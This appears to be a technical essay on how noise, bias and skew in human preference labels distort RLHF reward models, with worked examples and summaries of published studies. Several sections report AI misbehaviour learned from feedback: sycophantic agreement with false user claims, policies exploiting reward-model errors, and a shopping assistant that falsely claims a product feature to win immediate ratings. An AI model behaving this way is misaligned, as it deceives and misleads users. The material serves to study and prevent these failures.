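Some prompts are harder to judge than others. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all prompts with using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. If the noise is the same for all responses to a given prompt, the scores still rank those responses in the right order, but a one-point difference represents a different amount of utility from prompt to prompt.

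Suppose annotators have a decisiveness of 2 when they judge recipes and 0.5 when they judge legal arguments, and the better of two answers has 1 more unit of utility in both cases. The reward gaps are then 2 and 0.5. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained policy writes the better recipe 88% of the time and the better legal argument 62% of the time. Training has the most effect where answers are easy to judge, which may not be where a better answer helps people most.

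When noise differs between pairs of responses to the same prompt, even the order can change, as in Xing's example. The majorities can also be much narrower than in that example. Suppose answer A contains an obvious slip, B is the same answer with the slip corrected, and C is a better answer that takes a different approach. Annotators see at once that B improves on A, but comparing C with either of them takes effort. They choose B over A 95% of the time, C over A 60% and C over B 51%, so the majority is right about every pair.

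B wins 72% of its comparisons on average, C wins 55.5% and A wins 22.5%, so the fit gives B a score of 1.50, C 1.00 and A 0. These scores predict that people choose B over C 62% of the time, but they actually do so 49% of the time. B scores higher than C because it is easier to compare with A, the bad answer.

These shares don't limit how much utility the mistake could lose. C might be slightly better than B, or far better in a way that few annotators had time to notice, and either could produce a 51% majority. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting would put C first here, because the noise hasn't reversed any majority.

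A developer can detect this failure with the loop check described earlier, since the log-odds from B to A to C and back to B sum to 2.94 − 0.41 + 0.04 ≈ 2.58 instead of zero. The same check would not reveal a problem with the recipes and legal arguments, because the noise multiplies all log-odds within each prompt by the same factor, so every loop still sums to zero.

### What economists learned about scale

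Researchers who study how people choose products or travel routes met these problems long before RLHF. Many of their surveys ask each person to make a series of hypothetical choices, and respondents may get tired. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, tested for this with a method that allows the amount of unexplained variation to differ between types of data. The method can test for fatigue by fitting the same tastes to early and late choices but giving each group its own scale. A lower scale for the late choices means people chose less consistently as the survey went on.

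Developers could use the same method on annotators by estimating decisiveness separately for the start and end of a working session. They would need to show the pairs in random order, since the later pairs might otherwise be harder. The comparison is informative because the same people make both sets of choices and their tastes presumably don't change within a few hours.

No such assumption is available for comparing one person with another. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, published in 2010, examined the claim that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is variation in scale, and compared several models on ten datasets. The paper's model multiplies each person's tastes by a personal scale factor. Many researchers have since claimed that this model separates differences in scale from differences in taste. Hess and Train reply that neither it nor any competing model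 can.

They give the example of programmes that offer rebates and loans to people who buy energy-efficient appliances. Suppose people's responses to rebates and loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some people may like both kinds of incentive. Others may prefer rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers the correlation. Decisive people respond more strongly to everything in the model, which raises it. Many combinations of these three effects would give 0.3, and we can't tell from the data which one is correct.

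When a model has a single scale parameter, that parameter absorbs as much of the correlation between tastes as it can, so it is usually statistically significant whether or not people differ in scale. Hess and Train allow only a weak test, which compares this model with a more general one that estimates a separate correlation for every pair of tastes. If the general model fits no better, scale may be the only source of correlation, or there may be too little data to reveal other sources. Likewise, a developer who adds a decisiveness parameter and gets a better fit has not shown that some annotators are more careful than others.

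### A separate decisiveness for each annotator

The most common correction keeps one reward model for everyone but gives each annotator j a decisiveness γ_j, so that they choose y over y′ with probability σ(γ_j[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]). Doubling every γ_j and halving every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average γ_j to 1. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which γ_j varies with the type of prompt, since someone can be reliable about cooking and unreliable about law, and versions that predict γ_j from the annotator's background.

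Some methods also use these estimates to choose whom to ask. In this model, a choice by someone with decisiveness γ carries γ²·σ′(γΔ) of information about a gap Δ. For a gap of 0.2, a choice by someone with a decisiveness of 3 carries 33 times as much information as a choice by someone with a decisiveness of 0.5. For a gap of 2, the less decisive person's choice carries about twice as much as the more decisive person's, because the more decisive person picks the better response almost every time, which shows which response is better but reveals little about how much better it is.

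The model has only one reward function, so it has to treat disagreement as noise. Suppose 60% of annotators want exactly the opposite of the other 40% on every pair, and all are equally careful. If the decisiveness parameter γ_j can't be negative, the best fit sets it to zero for everyone in the minority, as though they clicked at random, and the reward model learns only the majority's tastes. A developer who then sends more work to the annotators with high estimated decisiveness also removes the minority from the panel.

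One way to avoid this is to measure each person's decisiveness on pairs that people agree about, using golden questions, which are test items for which the developer already knows the right answer. If one annotator gets 95% of them right and another gets 73%, the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.99, so the first annotator is about three times as decisive, provided that both care equally about those answers being right. The developer can then divide each person's log-odds on other pairs by that person's decisiveness before averaging. In the example where half the panel gains 1 and half loses 1, the log-odds of +0.5 and −3 become +1 and −1, which correctly average to 0. This correction requires either repeated judgements or a separate model for each person, and it assumes that people are as careful with ordinary pairs as with golden questions.

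### Shrinking rating scales

Ratings pose a similar problem, because some people use the whole of a 0–100 scale and others only a narrow part of it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line for each rater j:

rating = a_j·r(x, y) + b_j + error

The offset b_j is the rating that the person gives to a response with a score of zero, and the slope a_j is how many rating points they add for each point of reward. Many raters have supplied too few ratings to estimate a slope reliably, so Raj moves each estimate towards the population's average slope:

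shrunk slope = ω_j·a_j + (1 − ω_j)·a_pop, with ω_j = τ²/(τ² + V_j)

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters and V_j is the sampling variance of rater j's estimated slope. If τ² is 4 and V_j is 12, then ω_j is ¼. If the population's average slope is 5, a rater's estimated slope of 9 shrinks to 6. Offsets shrink by the same rule.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM. One line for everybody predicted new ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, 8.58% less than with the single line. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, shrinkage reduced the error by 9.66% compared with the single line. But when Raj trained reward models based on three Llama language models to score coherence, shrinkage made predictions worse for two of them.

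Demographic data was a poor substitute for a rater's own ratings. Raj compared the fitted lines with six characteristics, including age, region, education and political orientation. Only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

Shrinkage brings a developer only slightly closer to average utility. It left accuracy on pairs of responses at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher. Some of the improvement in predicted ratings remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. That part comes from the offsets, which cancel when a developer compares the same rater's predicted ratings of two responses. The slopes contributed less, and they are as ambiguous as decisiveness, because a rater with a steep slope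 may feel strongly or may give extreme ratings freely. To average utilities, a developer would have to keep the difference in the first case and remove it in the second.

Graded comparisons have the same weakness. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learns from the data how large a score gap each label implies. The models predicted the label to within one level about 85% of the time. But the thresholds between labels are the same for all annotators, so anyone who is quick to choose "significantly better" is treated as having stronger preferences.

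### Anchored variance models

Distributional preference learning lets noise vary between responses by giving each one a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise choices can't determine the scale of these numbers, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. In their experiments, the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and the model performed about as well as the standard Bradley-Terry fit.

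They fix the scale with two extra labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal curve Φ reaches those probabilities. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds the lower threshold with probability 84% and the higher with probability 50%, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the response's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The labels thus distinguish between two responses of equal average quality when people judge one more consistently than the other.

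Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several labels per pair and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of these datasets, MultiPref, the standard fit scored 71.7%, the model without anchors 73.2%, and three anchored versions between 78.4% and 82.1%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, at least two of the anchored versions scored lower than the standard fit, at 56.3% and 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

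The researchers also trained policies on the reward models and used a larger reward model to grade the results. Quality held up throughout training for policies trained on the anchored versions. It soon fell for policies trained on the unanchored model or on a Bradley-Terry model fit to majority votes, as they learned to exploit errors in the scores.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from fixing the scale. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and the competing methods did not use them. The anchored versions may have done better partly because they learned from a stronger model's assessments of each response. Anchor labels from a model also put the means in that model's units rather than in units of people's utility. Developers could ask people for the labels instead, but each person would have to mean the same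 thing by "acceptable" and "good". Otherwise, a strict annotator could place a response below the threshold while a lenient one places it above, even if both value it equally.

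## Assumption four: noise does not reverse the order

The fourth assumption is that, for every pair of responses, more than half of each person's choices go to the response with higher utility for that person. In the formal version by Sun and colleagues, an annotator picks the better response with probability ξ(Δ), which rises with the utility gap Δ and stays between ½ and 1. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition. So do annotators who sometimes click at random, because random clicks move the better response's share of choices towards one half but never below it.

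If raters consistently lean towards one kind of response, the worse response can win most of the choices. Suppose a user says something false, one response agrees and another corrects the mistake. The correction is better by 0.5, but raters lean towards agreement by 1, so they choose as if the agreeable response were better by 0.5. It wins σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of choices. The correction has a 13% chance of winning a majority by luck with ten labels, and less than a 1% chance with 100. With 10,000 labels, the developer can estimate the score gap to within about 0.04, but the gap is 0.50 in favour of the wrong response. Taking a majority vote on each pair, which restored the correct order in some earlier examples, makes the error larger here because it records the agreeable response as the unanimous winner.

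In the 70/30 population, each person mostly chose the response that was better for them, and the error came from pooling their choices. Here, even a reward model fitted to a single annotator would get the order wrong. The order reverses only when the better response's advantage is smaller than the lean. A correction that was better by 2 would still be chosen 73% of the time.

### Agreement with the user's stated view

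A language model is sycophantic if it goes along with a user's view when it ought to disagree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of this in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They described each response by its features and used logistic regression to find which features predicted the annotators' choices. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

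Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. A language model graded the responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, it matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time. The table shows how often the response that people preferred was the more agreeable one.

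| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More minus less | The same difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If the responses were otherwise equally good, 59% would correspond to a lean of about 0.36, much smaller than the 1 in the example above. Much of that lean is also harmless. For valid factual claims, where agreement is correct, the difference was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But a reward model trained on many such cases may learn that agreement is good in general and reward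 it even when the user is wrong.

The 23.4-point figure shows where to look for reversals but doesn't prove that any occurred. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different language models, and the more agreeable one may have won because it was clearer or more complete. In Chatbot Arena, the difference rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

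### How training amplifies the lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a lean from the labels to the trained policy. For a prompt containing a false claim, they take every pair made up of one agreeing response and one correcting response, convert the share of choices that the agreeing response wins into log-odds, and average:

B = E[ln(p/(1 − p))]

The responses in this average come from the reference policy. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices exactly, B is the amount by which agreeing responses outscore corrections on average. In the example with a lean of 1, B is 0.5.

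Suppose the reference policy agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time. Training on the learned reward multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β), so the trained policy agrees 41% of the time with β = 1 and 84% with β = 5. Training on the true utilities with β = 5 would reduce agreement to 3%. If the reference policy agreed only 0.1% of the time, training on the learned reward with β = 5 would raise agreement to only 1.2%.

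The sign of B predicts the direction of change only when β is small. Suppose there is one correction and ten equally likely agreeing responses. Nine of the ten are preferred to the correction 55% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd flattery, is preferred to it only 5% of the time. The average log-odds is 0.9·0.20 − 0.1·2.94 ≈ −0.11, which favours the correction. But training with β = 5 almost eliminates the flattery and makes the other nine more likely. If the reference policy agreed half the time, the trained policy agrees 71% of the time.

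To see how common such leans are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment confirms the link between scores and behaviour, but it doesn't show that the labels caused the scores, because a reward model that is bad at judging facts could also prefer wrong answers.

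Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing how often the policy agrees. In the example with 30% agreement, that penalty is 0.5, and the trained policy still agrees 30% of the time, far above the 3% that true utilities would produce.

Replacing annotators with an AI judge can introduce the same lean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on these instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. The first group of models agreed inappropriately more often than the second, by 0.34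 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. When the researchers picked values at random, the differences went in both directions, so an AI judge's lean depends on which values its instructions favour.

### Judging before the consequences are known

Advice often succeeds or fails only after the conversation ends, so an annotator must predict how well it will turn out. The response can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products when the shopper cannot. Buying a product that fails to meet the shopper's requirement has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. A suitable purchase is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable product.

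Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the assistant admits this, the shopper buys nothing and the utility is 0. If it falsely claims that one of them has 8K resolution, the shopper makes a bad purchase and the utility is −1. A shopper who rates the conversation immediately may still prefer the false answer. When the researchers trained language models on immediate feedback from a simulated judge, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell.

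Their remedy, *hindsight simulation*, postpones the rating until a language model has simulated what the shopper does and how it turns out. The judge then compares the two conversations knowing the outcomes. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant can't raise its reward by creating false hopes.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two assistants, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight simulation. A simulated judge gave the training feedback for both, but the results in the table come from real people.

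| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference of 0.05 in the first row could easily be due to chance, so people's first ratings failed to distinguish two assistants whose advice differed greatly in value. This is closer to raters choosing at random than to most of them preferring the worse assistant. The training run is better evidence of an actual reversal, because satisfaction and utility moved in opposite directions, but the judge there was a language model.

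Shopping is also an easy case for hindsight simulation, because a table of product features determines whether the purchase was good. For advice about a career or an illness, the simulator would have to guess the outcome, and its mistakes could favour one kind of advice over another even if the assistant could not exploit them through persuasion. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with several stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

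### Beliefs about what the system can do

When annotators compare plans or unfinished actions, their choices also depend on how well they expect the system to complete them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long road is better if it drives clumsily.

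Suppose the short road is worth 1 if the car arrives and −10 if it crashes, and the long road is worth 0. Annotators who think the car has a 2% chance of crashing value the short road at 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 and choose it 69% of the time. If the real chance is 20%, the short road is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is less than the long road. Annotators who have all seen the same demonstration that makes the car look safer than it is will all make this mistake, so adding more of these annotators doesn't help.

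To test whether beliefs affect choices, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each group.

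Participants who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is modest evidence that beliefs shift choices, but it doesn't show that the shift is large enough to reverse a majority.

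A simulation by the same researchers suggests that an annotator's accurate beliefs about how well the agent controls its movements usually help but are not always best. A simulated agent moved around a grid with cliffs and took a random step some fraction of the time. When that fraction was 50%, labels from a simulated annotator who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one who assumed perfect control. At 10%, the annotator who assumed perfect control did better, 3.11 to 1.47.

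Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them what the current version does. The demonstrations have to be representative, because a developer who hides the failures could use the same procedure to steer annotators towards the labels the developer wants.

### Answers made up on the spot

Sometimes an annotator has no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer a non-attitude if the person had no view, and a constructed preference if the person formed one on the spot from whatever caught their attention. In PRISM, the researchers found people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another,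 perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

The researchers classified 44 such conflicts and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common the problem is. Their estimates for PRISM range from 20% to 55% of similar pairs, depending on which pairs are counted.

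Wording also affected the ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Unstable answers are ordinary noise if they are equally likely to go either way, but they can reverse the order if something pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose response A is better than B by 0.5, but half the time annotators have no view and pick whichever response comes first. If the interface always shows B first, annotators choose A only ½·σ(0.5) ≈ 31% of the time. If it randomises which response comes first, the unstable answers become ordinary noise and annotators choose A 56% of the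 time.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, so the bias was towards leniency. But the two figures cited earlier from the paper's abstract overstate the effect of removing these annotators. The 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

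The 18.6% of prompts with reversed majorities appears to be the sum of two results. In an appendix's simulations of five-person panels, the majority changed for 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when it came from the less consistent half. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed only about 11% of majorities.

The way the researchers measured inconsistency in this analysis is also a problem. They compared how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts, so someone who sees a real difference between two prompts about privacy would count as inconsistent. Lenient annotators may therefore be less careless than the measure implies, and more willing to distinguish mild cases from serious ones.

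### Bias on only some prompts

Leans of this kind probably affect some prompts much more than others, as the figures for invalid moral claims suggest. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models feedback that is misleading on only a fraction α of prompts. The model has two possible worlds, which differ in which response is better on those prompts. In one world, labels favour the better response with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. Gaikwad proves that, in at least one of the worlds, any method using n labels loses at least

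(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), with κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

where γ is the value lost by acting as if the wrong world were real. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, this bound falls below 1% of γ after about 800 labels, which might suggest that enough data solves the problem.

No amount of data solves this problem. Suppose A is the better response in one world and B is the better response in another, but A wins 60% of choices in both. The labels then have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method must lose at least half of γ in one of them.

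Gaikwad also concludes that a developer with a tool that flags the affected prompts can solve the problem by collecting more labels on those prompts and following the majority. This fails for the same reason, since the majority on the flagged prompts favours A in both worlds. The developer also needs verified answers to some of the flagged prompts, or needs to know the direction of the bias. The flag still helps the developer choose which answers to verify. If 5% of prompts are affected, an expert who checks 1,000 random prompts will see only about 50 affected ones.

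### How to detect a reversal

Testing a reward model on held-out labels can't reveal a reversal, because those labels have the same bias. The loop check can also miss a bias, as it did with the one towards familiar formats. To detect a reversal, developers need a second judgement that the suspected cause doesn't affect.

For factual questions, experts can re-label some pairs. The most informative pairs contain one response that agrees with a false claim and one that corrects it. If 62% of ordinary annotators prefer the response that agrees, about 70 choices are enough to put that share two standard errors above one half, and the experts can then establish whether the majority is wrong. Experts are less useful for questions of taste, where they are an unrepresentative panel.

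Changing the presentation can expose a lean even if nobody knows the right answer. To test for an effect of position, developers can show each pair in both orders. To test for agreement, they can keep the two responses and change the view that the user states, provided that both responses still make sense. In the example with a true gap of 0.5 and a lean of 1, this gives:

| View the user states | Share choosing the correct response | Log-odds |
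|---|---|---|
| The false view | 38% | −0.5 |
| No view | 62% | +0.5 |
| The true view | 82% | +1.5 |

The log-odds change by 1 from each row to the next, which is the size of the lean. The first and last rows average 0.5, the true gap. This averaging works if the lean is equally strong in both directions and the user's stated view doesn't change how valuable the responses are.

Delayed judgement tests whether people would choose differently once they knew the consequences. Liang and colleagues found that learning the outcome lowered average satisfaction with the first assistant by 1.09 points and left satisfaction with the second almost unchanged. To apply this test to preference data, developers would ask the same people to compare the same pair again after seeing how each response turned out. If most of the changes favour the same kind of response, the original judgements were biased.

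Repeating questions is cheaper: Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, though an agreement rate of 70% measured on 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Repetition also misses consistent bias. A rater who always favours flattery will give the same answer each time, so developers need to vary the wording or the order as well.

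### When agreement is part of what people value

All these examples assume that liking agreement is an error. But people may enjoy being agreed with, and that enjoyment may be part of their utility. If agreement adds 1 to the user's utility, the agreeable response is better by 0.5, and a share of 62% correctly reflects this. The choices are the same whether the 1 is real utility or an error, so no amount of ordinary preference data can show which it is.

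The reply is convincing in some cases. A grieving person may want comfort rather than correction, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider it appropriate to acknowledge a user's experience when the context calls for it. The reply is less convincing when people like a response because they misunderstand it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If the participants had knowingly enjoyed flattery, they would have had no reason to rate the models as less biased.

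To separate the two, researchers can tell people that the user's claim is false, show them the evidence and ask them to choose again. People who value agreement for its own sake should keep their choice, while people who chose the agreeing response because they believed the claim should switch. Regret provides similar evidence when a choice has consequences, since a shopper who returns a product probably didn't value the false claim that led them to buy it.

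Comparing different annotators could also help. Shapira and colleagues distinguish raters who favour agreement because it seems supportive from raters who share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the lean towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Testing this conjecture would not show which cause is responsible, because an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake and also doesn't have the pleasure of being agreed with. Developers would need to record what each rater believes about the claim. If raters who know that it is false still prefer the agreeable response, a shared mistake can't be the reason.

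The lean of 1 may be a mixture of, say, 0.3 comfort that people really value and 0.7 error. The correction is then better by 0.2. Uninformed people choose it 38% of the time, and fully informed people would choose it 55% of the time. A developer who treated the whole lean as error would get the order right but would overestimate the correction's advantage as 0.5.

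## Assumption five: preferences are normally distributed

If individuals' deviations from average utility are independent and share a common distribution, a reward model is guaranteed to rank responses by average utility, but the gaps between its scores can still be distorted. The fifth assumption, that these deviations are normally distributed, makes the gaps correct up to a common factor, because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal.

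### The Gaussian formula

Take a pair of responses with average gap Δ. Let people's gaps be normally distributed around Δ with standard deviation s, and let choice noise add an independent normal term with standard deviation t. The two sources of variation together have variance s² + t², so the share choosing the first response is

p = Φ(Δ / √(s² + t²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A developer who fits scores with Φ in place of the logistic function σ recovers Δ/√(s² + t²) for every pair, if the fit sets the noise to 1. With s = 2 and t = 1, each score gap is 45% of the true gap, and tuning β makes up the difference. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a choice model with normal noise in 1927, 25 years before the Bradley-Terry model.

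RLHF normally uses σ, but σ(x) is close to Φ(x/1.6). Logistic noise therefore behaves much like normal noise with t = 1.6, and the fitted gap is approximately

Δ / √(1 + πs²/8)

With s = 2, the approximation shrinks an average gap of 1 to about 0.62. The exact value is 0.61, and average gaps of 3 and 6 shrink to exactly calculated values of 1.90 and 4.24. These are reductions of 39%, 37% and 29%, so correcting with a single factor works well for moderate gaps but overestimates large ones.

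The factor is the same for all pairs only if s is the same for all pairs. With s = 4, an average gap of 1 becomes 0.37. If two pairs have the same average gap, the more divisive pair gets the smaller score gap. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues allows for this by estimating a separate spread for each response. It still assumes that the deviations for the two responses are independent, so it overstates s when people who like one response also tend to like the other.

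### Normal tastes and mixed logit

Economists usually model disagreement as differences in how much people value an option's features. In a mixed logit model, each person's tastes are numbers that measure how much they value each feature, and the noise in their choices is logistic. Aouad and colleagues call the version with normally distributed tastes the workhorse of economic research on varied preferences.

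In this model, s can't be the same for every pair. If two responses differ twice as much in every feature, the average gap and s, the spread of people's gaps, both double. An average gap of 1 with s = 2 then becomes an average gap of 2 with s = 4, and the fitted gap rises from 0.62 to only 0.74. A reward model that is linear in the features would double the fitted gap, so it can't match both pairs and its fit is a compromise between them.

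The compromise can get the relative importance of features wrong. Aouad and colleagues give a condition under which the standard fit recovers it, and say that for normally distributed tastes this essentially requires tastes for different features to vary independently. Independence is not quite enough. Suppose tastes vary independently and the average person values two features equally, but tastes for the second vary more. The standard fit then gives the second feature too little weight, because people with strong tastes count for less than they would in a true average.

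### Symmetry is enough for the majority

The reward model orders a single pair correctly if people's utility gaps are symmetric around the average, even if they aren't normally distributed. Symmetry means that a gap 3 above the average is as common as a gap 3 below it.

Write η for a person's difference from the average gap, and g(t) = E[F(t + η)] for the share choosing the first response when the average gap is t. Symmetry means that η and −η have the same distribution. Since F(−x) = 1 − F(x),

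g(0) = E[F(η)] = E[F(−η)] = 1 − E[F(η)] = 1 − g(0)

so g(0) = ½. The function g rises with t because F does. The share is therefore above one half when the average gap is positive and below one half when it is negative. The spread can differ from pair to pair, and so can the noise function, because the argument looks at one pair at a time.

Because the standard fit combines data from different pairs, it can rank responses differently from average utility even when preferences are symmetrically distributed. In a counterexample by Aouad and colleagues, responses differ in two features, say accuracy and formality. Half the population values accuracy at 2 per unit and formality at −1, while the other half values them at 0 and 1. The average values are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for formality. If differences in the two features are independent and standard normal, the standard fit gives formality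 23% of the weight of accuracy. It then gives a higher score to a response that is 0.2 units less accurate and 1 unit more formal than the alternative, although that response's average utility is 0.2 lower and only 46% of people choose it.

The proof requires symmetry in the gap between two responses. Aouad and colleagues state their general assumption about each response separately, which is too weak. Let response A have an average utility of 0.5 and B an average of 0, and divide people into three equal groups:

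| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Third | 3.5 | −3 | +6.5 |

The deviations are −3, 0 and +3 for A and 0, +3 and −3 for B, so both sets are symmetric. But the gaps between A and B are lopsided, and with logistic noise only 38% of choices go to A, the better response on average. This problem does not arise in the linear version of the theory, because that version assumes people's whole lists of tastes are symmetric around the average. It also does not arise if the deviations for the two responses are independent draws from one distribution, because the difference between two such draws is symmetric even when the distribution is skewed.

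People must also share a noise function. In the earlier panel where half gained 1 and half lost 1, the gaps were symmetric around zero, but the response won only 33.5% of choices because the people who disliked it chose less noisily.

### Mean and median

If people choose without noise, each person votes for the response with the higher utility for them, however small the gap between the two. A response then wins a majority when the median gap in its favor is positive. The median gap equals the mean if the distribution is symmetric, but the two can differ if it is skewed. In the 70/30 population, for example, the median gap is +1 but the mean is negative.

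A more gradual skew could arise when nearly everybody dislikes errors but some people dislike them far more than others. Suppose a short answer saves everyone time worth 1.3 units of utility but contains an error. The disutility of the error follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.65. The median person gains 0.3 from the short answer, but the mean effect across people is a loss of 0.35. If there is no noise in their choices, 60% of people choose the short answer.

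With logistic noise, the share choosing the short answer falls to 49.6%, so a narrow majority chooses the answer with higher average utility. Noise helps because a person who loses a little from the short answer now chooses it nearly half the time, while a person who loses a lot still reliably rejects it. The share therefore partly reflects how strong people's preferences are. As noise grows relative to the differences in utility between the two answers, the majority follows the mean more closely but also becomes harder to measure.

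Skew can do only limited damage, because the mean and median of any distribution differ by at most one standard deviation. If the average utility gap between two responses is larger than the standard deviation of that gap across people, a majority must favour the better response when choices are noiseless. Skew therefore matters mainly when people disagree a lot relative to how much better one response is on average.

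### Five populations with the same average

The populations in the table all have an average gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, with logistic noise. Ideally, a reward model fitted to this one pair would return a gap of 1 for each population.

| Shape | People's gaps | Share choosing the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bell curve around 1 | 59.0% | +0.37 |
| Two equal peaks | 5 for half, −3 for half | 52.0% | +0.08 |
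| Heavy tails on both sides | 1 for 98%, about 29 for 1%, about −27 for 1% | 72.6% | +0.98 |
| Skewed, with a few large gains | −1 for 80%, 9 for 20% | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Skewed, with a few large losses | 3 for 80%, −7 for 20% | 76.2% | +1.17 |

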